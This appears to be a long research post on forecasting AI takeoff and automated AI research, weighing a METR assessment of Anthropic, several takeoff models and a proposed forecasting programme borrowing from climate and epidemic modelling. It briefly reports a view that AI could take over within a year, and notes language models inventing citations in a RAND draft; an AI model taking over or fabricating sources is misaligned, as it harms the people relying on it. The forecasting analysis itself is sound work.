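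The procedure assumes that one of the model's own unlikely runs is what actually happened. This is risky because the result may instead mean that the model is wrong. As a made-up example, suppose someone was 90% confident in the model and thought the result had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the result, the two possibilities have weights of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so confidence in the model falls to 55%. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations, even though it comes from the most detailed method.

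An outside analysis had reached almost the same date before METR's report. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analysed the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, put a faster time-horizon trend into the AI Futures Model, and got SAR around February 2027. At that time, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. The similar dates show that the model predicts SAR in early 2027 when given very fast recent progress, whatever caused that progress.

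Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the inputs and the structure of their model, and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding in the period just before an Automated Coder. The model's own formula for experiments shows why that is a natural place to look. If software contributes half of AI progress and nothing else accelerated, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast:

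0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

If coding and experiment compute have equal weights and research taste doesn't change, coding would have to be about 6.6 times as fast to produce that. If AI has the taste of a median researcher, which raises the company's average taste by about 12%, coding would still have to be about five times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast. Either coding uplift was much higher than he thought, or AI was helping with parts of research where, in the model, it contributes little until later.

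### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

1. **Only software sped up.** If training compute grows as before and algorithms used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.
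2. **Labour is only half of research.** If labour and experiment compute matter equally, in the Cobb–Douglas form, research output rises with the square root of labour. A factor of 2 to 3 in output then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about 10.

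She means that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, not that there would be ten times as many staff.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. This is weak support because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Under Greenblatt's rule for converting researcher uplift into overall progress, an uplift of only 3.5 is enough to double progress. For the 1.7-fold increase due to AI alone, the required uplift is 2.6, almost the same as Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from Anthropic's code output. The same observation could therefore mean that researchers work about three times as fast or ten times as fast, depending on the conversion.

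Cotra's simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, puts superintelligence within a year if AI already multiplies research labour by ten and each new model multiplies it further.

### Shorter timelines are one thing, an explosion another

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people had conflated. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating, even on a fixed stock of computers, until AI reaches superintelligence. He updated strongly towards the first and moderately towards the second.

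For the second, he divides the feedback loop into three stages:

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour, so this stage is much stronger than he had thought.
- **More labour produces more research.** If labour alone roughly doubled the pace, experiment compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as some economists believed. It could still become one later, and Davidson always considered that the more plausible worry.
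- **More research produces better AI.** Some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He therefore thinks this stage slightly stronger than before.

Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate of at least one stage. If they doubt that AI supplied the extra labour, they have to conclude that research has become more productive. In his revised version, Davidson adds that the speed-up might come from better coding, greater skill at research, or something else.

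The second stage can be checked against the formula for substituting labour for computing power. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double the pace of research. The 1.7 implies software progress 2.4 times as fast, above that ceiling. If METR is right about the cause, complementarity that strong is hard to defend, while the milder value in the AI Futures Model is easily compatible with this speedup.

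A rough calculation supports Davidson's caution about the loop as a whole. On METR's chart, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*. If research labour went from no uplift to Cotra's tenfold over those 29 points, each point raised it by about 8%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15% per point. Anthropic's points may not be worth the same as Epoch's, and Lifland and colleagues argue that the gain per point has been growing. But even a tenfold uplift within a year would not by itself show that the loop had passed the threshold.

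Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that there will be an intelligence explosion. Even without one, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks the world is unprepared for that too.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The public evidence allows a more ordinary explanation. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Growth in the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Growth in Anthropic's scores did not speed up similarly until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Each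 company has sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration because they were not yet good enough.

This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR itself thought that other factors had helped to start the acceleration. METR's judgement that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration is based on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. On the public data alone, the late arrival of reinforcement learning explains the chart at least as well as AI research assistance does.

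More than one curve also fits the chart's data. Dprkay refitted it with a one-time jump for the larger Mythos models and found that growth still became 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. Dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major cause, and one favoured a factor unrelated to AI that Anthropic redacted. With so few models and such wide error bars, the apparent change could be partly noise. Mowshowitz replies that a jump alone could explain the public models, but not the unreleased ones that METR added to the chart.

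Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He thinks growth in experiment compute probably drove part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from experiment compute. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, Cotra's second step overstates the increase in labour. The evidence against a compute bottleneck would also be weaker, because Anthropic would have eased the bottleneck by buying more compute.

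Tadepalli also objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied AI research, so its results don't show whether an AI that excels at it will soon match top experts in medicine, law or management. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come at this step, because progress in those fields may need data that AI companies can't produce for themselves. The AI Futures Model treats the step as more AI research, so reaching SAR sooner automatically means reaching TED-AI sooner. METR's report gives a reader who doesn't accept that assumption reason to expect SAR sooner, but much less reason to expect TED-AI in 2027.

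Forecasts have since diverged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who once made the best-known case for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The first real test of the models comes at the end of 2027. If there is no SAR by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the filtered model and most of the simpler extrapolations will have predicted it too early.

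## What would a good research programme look like?

AI forecasters could copy a good deal from influenza forecasting and climate science. In the early 2010s, people forecasting influenza in the United States had many of the problems that AI forecasters have now. They predicted different things, measured accuracy in different ways and often published months or years after the season. Rebecca Borchering of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described that period in a talk summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. The CDC responded by setting all forecasters the same challenge for the 2013–14 season. Climate scientists had started comparing their models on common terms almost twenty years earlier.

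### Many climate models, the same inputs

The World Climate Research Programme founded the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995. As Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, CMIP designs a set of simulations, and groups around the world run them on their own models and put the results in a public archive. Some simulations use the real history of greenhouse gases. Others are artificial, such as one in which atmospheric carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. Because every group makes the same change, differences between the results mostly reflect differences between the models.

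AI forecasters have no equivalent, but their published formulas allow a small trial. Suppose AI could do half of the tasks in research at no cost. The most that research labour could rise is:

| Model | Maximum increase |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model (coding tasks only) | 2.8 times |
| Tadepalli's model | 6 times |
| Full Takeoff Model | 8 times |
| GATE | Not applicable, because research depends only on money |

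The spread comes entirely from each model's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. Comparing arrival dates would mix the effect of this assumption with the effect of different guesses about computing power. In other standard experiments, modellers could switch off AI's help with research, stop the growth of computing power in 2028, or automate all research on fixed hardware.

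*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, has a sensible rule for cases like GATE's. Developers of a model with no ocean can skip the ocean tests if they declare this, but they can't skip a test of anything the model does produce.

AI forecasting is a small field, but that needn't prevent such a project. When climate modellers began comparing their results, only about ten groups could run simple atmospheric experiments, according to *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024), which adapts CMIP's approach to the study of distant planets. Paying for the work is a bigger problem. Dunne and colleagues note that modelling groups do most of the work in CMIP, while the scientists who analyse the results get much of the credit. A funder would probably have to pay AI modellers to run the common experiments.

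Agreement between models can also mislead. Decades of comparison had not removed an error that climate models shared. In the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, measured trends in surface temperature are at or beyond the edge of the range that the previous generation of CMIP models produced.

### What the epidemic forecast hubs found

The CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, modelling it on FluSight, the CDC's influenza project. Over 90 teams contributed (*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). They could use any method but had to submit forecasts in the same format. For deaths, this meant 23 quantiles for each of the next four weeks (*Chimeric forecasting*). A quantile is a value that the result has a stated chance of falling below. The hub usually combined forecasts by taking the median across all teams at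 each quantile (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*).

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks. One was a naive baseline whose central prediction was that deaths would stay at last week's level. The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline.

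The best single model had 37% less error, so combining the models improved little on it. But nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. The combined forecast was rarely the most accurate for a particular week and place, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also better calibrated. Its 95% ranges contained the result 90% of the time, while those of three individual models did so only about a third of the time.

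Influenza has been harder to forecast. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The combined forecast ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving more weight to the models with the best recent records improves a combined forecast, and the results varied by season. For national admissions in 2024–25, a weighted average based on the previous two weeks had 20% less error than the plain median. In 2022–23 the same method had more than twice the median's error. A weighted version did best each season, but not consistently the same one, so Frutos and colleagues suggest that the plain median may be the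 better choice for now. Weekly results from 30 teams didn't produce reliable weights, so a handful of AI predictions can't either.

The hubs' forecasts were worst when trends changed. COVID-19 models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Takeoff models are mainly attempts to predict a change of trend, over much longer periods.

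### What fails to carry over

Cramer and colleagues had more than half a million individual predictions to score, but the arrival of the first Automated Coder is a single event, and by then it will be too late to choose a better model. Until then, forecasters can be judged only on earlier events, and someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be wrong about takeoff.

Climate scientists also make projections that they can't check for decades. They test their models on the past, and much of the physics has support from other experiments. The growth equation in AI models has much weaker support. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI, points out that economists wrote the equation for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research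 effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

Combining forecasts also helps less when their authors make the same mistakes. If *n* models have equally large errors, and any two of those errors have a correlation of *c*, then:

typical error of the average = typical error of one model × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Few people write these models, so one from a team with different training and different data would be worth more than several variants of the existing ones. Averaging models helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose nine models each miss by about a year. If their errors are unrelated, the average misses by about four months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average misses by more than ten months, and even a thousand such models wouldn't bring that below ten.

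### Milestones and scores

The programme should start with milestones that outsiders can check. The current definition of an Automated Coder depends on what a company would prefer to give up, which outsiders can't observe. A test could instead take a random sample of a company's engineering work and measure whether AI agents without engineers complete more of it than engineers without AI. Forecasters would also agree in advance who runs the test and which company it covers. When they replace a milestone, they should keep forecasting the old one for a year or so, to show how much of any change in the forecast date comes from the new definition.

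The people who build a benchmark should be independent of the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND.

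Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These need a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which forecasters expect their best score if they report what they really believe. One example is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The last column shows the expected score without the square.

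| Reported chance | Expected Brier score | Expected score without the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, honesty does best. Without the square, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

For quantities, the hubs use the weighted interval score, which penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the result. The score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Forecasters therefore benefit from giving a narrow range only if they know enough to justify it. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% range of two to four doublings of time horizons in a year, and another gives one to five. If there are three doublings, the first scores 2 and the second 4. If there are four and a half, the first scores 7 and the second still scores 4.

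A scoring rule is no help if people can't agree on what happened. Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance that AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. By METR's central estimate, AI had reached that speedup, so a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. By the estimate that includes all developers, it had not, and the same forecast scores almost perfectly. The question should have specified which measurement would settle it.

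### Testing and criticising the models

Modellers can also test a model on the past by giving it only the data available at some earlier date. This is a weaker test than a real forecast, because people who remember what happened may choose assumptions that fit. METR or an AI company could solve that by holding back some results until modellers have submitted predictions.

When a forecast fails, modellers should rerun the same version of the model with the true values of its inputs. Crox did this with the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models. Reruns are possible only if modellers publish their code and keep every old version, with a log of what changed and how far each change moved the forecast date.

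Each model should also come with a report of which inputs matter most. Tadepalli does this well with Sobol indices, which give the share of the uncertainty in a result that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of one input. For whether an intelligence explosion occurs in his model, the index is 45% for growth in efficiency, 11% for growth in research effort and close to zero for growth in time horizons. Learning every input except efficiency growth would remove only 24% of the uncertainty. Better estimates of time horizon growth would therefore do little to answer this question, though they matter a great deal for predicting the date of an Automated Coder. The indices cover only uncertainty inside the model, so they can't show the importance of experiment compute, which the model leaves out.

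Outside criticism has improved the AI 2027 timelines model, but titotal reviewed it unprompted and received prize money only afterwards. A funder could instead hire a team to rebuild each important model from its written description, without looking at the code. Wherever the two versions gave different results, either the code or the description would be wrong. The funder could also pay another team to build a rival model on different principles, choosing its inputs before seeing anyone else's forecast dates.

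### Experiments on the uncertain numbers

Better statistics alone probably won't settle the returns to research, *r*. For language models, counting published papers as research effort gives an *r* of about 1.9. Ho and Whitfill also tried OpenAI's computing power and staff, with a weight of about two-thirds on computing power:

*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here 1.1 is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency, 1.3 that of computing power and 0.85 that of staff, all on a logarithmic scale. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for an explosion. Paper counts and OpenAI's records both miss outside contributions, which in OpenAI's case are the academic research that its staff build on. If computing power is fixed and labour has a weight of only a third, both estimates fall well below 1.

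Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. One would randomly give researchers different amounts of computing power and measure how much they improve the software. This bears directly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, for which Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same company data. With equal weights on computing power and labour, cutting a team's computing power would leave it with this much of its research effort:

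| σ | A quarter of the computing power | A sixteenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 39% | 30% |

Severe cuts would distinguish between the three values, while modest ones would hardly do so. Severe cuts are also cheap to test and resemble the conditions of an intelligence explosion, in which a growing number of AI researchers would share the same computers. Every team could start from the same code and have a month to reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed score. The organisers could then retest the results on larger models.

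The same set-up could measure λ, which determines how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. One group of 10 AI agents could work for 100 hours and another group of 100 agents for 10 hours, with the same total computing power. If λ is 1, the two groups should make about the same progress, but if it is 0.3, the larger group should make only a fifth as much. A difference that large is easy to see, and λ has a large effect on how quickly an explosion would become dramatic. The result would also capture some of the delays that adding researchers cannot avoid.

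Another of their experiments would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from data. Researchers could train old and new designs on both old and new data. As a made-up example, suppose the new design alone cuts the computation needed threefold, the new data alone fivefold, and the two together thirtyfold. The separate gains multiply to only fifteen, so the remaining factor of two comes from using them together, and researchers who changed only one at a time would miss it.

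Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if data turned out to explain most of the progress. Whether this follows depends on where the data comes from. An AI that can do research could filter web pages or write synthetic text by itself, but it might still need people to supply records of skilled work. The experiment should therefore count these two kinds of data separately.

They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Doing this properly takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organisations could try it. Outsiders could still run a series of tests, each ten times as large as the last, and see whether the ranking of the algorithms stops changing.

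A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, but that research rarely assigns computing power at random. The commenter would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as poor generalisation or an inability to keep learning on the job. That would help more in predicting when AI can take over research, but less in predicting what happens afterwards, which depends on numbers like σ and λ.

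### What redaction costs

AI companies already hold much of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues list productivity figures, logs of code changes and records of how research projects progress, and suggest sharing them with regulators or independent evaluators through a trusted consortium. A company that publishes such data on its own may help its competitors or attract regulation, so a joint agreement has a better chance of working.

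METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the limits of giving access to data without publishing it. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't redo the estimate with different assumptions or use the data in another model.

Tadepalli ran into a similar problem because Anthropic published only totals from its ratings of how far AI automates each kind of research task. He had to rely on the lengths of METR's tasks instead. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates between 30% and 73% of the work that still needs people.

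Even so, the missing data on efficiency may be more valuable than the task ratings. In his analysis, that range accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 45% for efficiency. His main estimate of efficiency growth is that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. He based it on the prices of a few openly available models over about a year and a half. AI companies could measure this rate directly for their own models. Publishing only the yearly rate would reveal nothing about how a model works, although competitors would learn something about the company's pace.

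Companies could release other figures after a year's delay, or run outside researchers' code on private data and publish the output. They could also let two groups assess the same evidence separately. If the groups reached very different conclusions, readers who never saw the data would still learn how much the conclusions depended on judgement.

### How current practice compares

| Part of the programme | What exists | What is missing |
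|---|---|---|
| Shared milestones | Written definitions from individual groups | Common definitions that someone can test |
| Public code and a version log | The AI Futures Project's code and lists of changes | The same from every group |
| Dated predictions | Reviews of AI 2027's predictions, and public tournaments | Regular probability forecasts from the models themselves |
| Withheld data | Occasional reruns by critics | Tests planned before the results are known |
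| Reports on which inputs matter | Tadepalli's indices | Comparable figures for the other models |
| Replication and criticism | Volunteers, small prizes and METR's simplified model | Steady funding |
| Different models | A few, mostly by people who know each other | Independent teams |

The AI Futures Project comes closest to following this list. Its August 2026 update explained each change to the model and gave each author's forecast separately. It also reported that the model had wrongly treated today's pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. As AI began to help noticeably, this error made the forecast dates too early.

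The weaknesses are mostly lapses in discipline. The update was supposed to cover the second quarter of the year, but other publications and unfinished code delayed it until August. Some of its input data dated from the previous December. The project disclosed that it had dropped some old predictions when it regraded AI 2027, but a list fixed in advance would have left less room to choose which predictions to grade. Comparing events with a single scenario also can't replace scoring probability forecasts.

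Sarma and colleagues judge the field more harshly. They find few independent models and no systematic attempts to reproduce results, identify coding errors or test other assumptions. That gives too little credit to titotal and Johnson, who had done much of this for AI 2027 in 2025, but it is fair about the rest of the field. The review is less convincing when it treats the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models as agreement between independent methods. Prediction-market traders read the models, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives.

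### Would simple extrapolation do as well?

It might for short-term forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about 56 minutes in early 2025. The table shows what three rules from that spring would have predicted for 21 months later.

| Rule | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, the trend since 2019 | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 24 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 58 hours |
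| METR's measurement in November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then. The middle rule did best, and it needs no theory of how AI research works. But the first rule is just as simple and was off by a factor of almost four. Choosing the middle rule over the first still required judging that the faster recent growth would last.

The most accurate COVID-19 forecasting models included some that simulated how the disease spread and others that mostly fitted curves, so a model didn't have to simulate the spread to forecast well. But 11 models beat the naive baseline one week ahead and 19 did so four weeks ahead, which suggests that modelling adds more over longer periods. A tournament for AI models should include simple extrapolations made under fixed rules. If a detailed model can't beat them a year ahead, its author needs to give some other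 reason to trust its account of takeoff.

### Is there time?

The pace of AI is a serious objection to careful review. Four companies released leading models within 25 days in late 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment, needed two updates between editions that year. Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s, and that most of their own research agenda would then come too late. Several forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a two-year programme of experiments could finish after one already exists.

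Some of this work could start within weeks. The COVID-19 hub, for example, opened about a month after teams began publishing forecasts. A dozen people would need to do little more than agree on a common format, a naive baseline and a few standard experiments. The experiments on computing power could follow within months if they used AI agents. New institutions like those in climate science would take years to build, and are worth building mainly in case the short timelines are wrong.

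AI could also speed up reviewing. RAND's team had language models write most of the first draft of its review, but the draft cited papers that didn't exist, so the team had to check every citation. AI is better suited to rebuilding a model from its description, because people can compare the rebuilt program's outputs with the original's. It is less suited to judging whether an assumption is reasonable, particularly if every reviewer uses the same few AI systems.

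### Forecasts that change the outcome

Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip became a target for the semiconductor industry. He later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. A forecast of rapid AI progress could also help make itself true by attracting money and researchers. Or it could lead a government to slow development, in which case the forecast may look wrong because people believed it.

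Epidemic forecasters have this problem too, since a prediction of many deaths can make people stay at home. The COVID-19 hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible policy, but most teams assumed particular policies. A separate US project, the Scenario Modelling Hub, made longer-term projections under stated conditions. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* notes that its evaluation considered both how plausible the scenarios were and how well calibrated the models were.

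Conditional forecasts also suit AI, and the AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. It should also specify what would count as a slowdown, such as a legal limit on training runs or a company publicly delaying a model for safety reasons. Otherwise, if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters could use almost any delay as an excuse.
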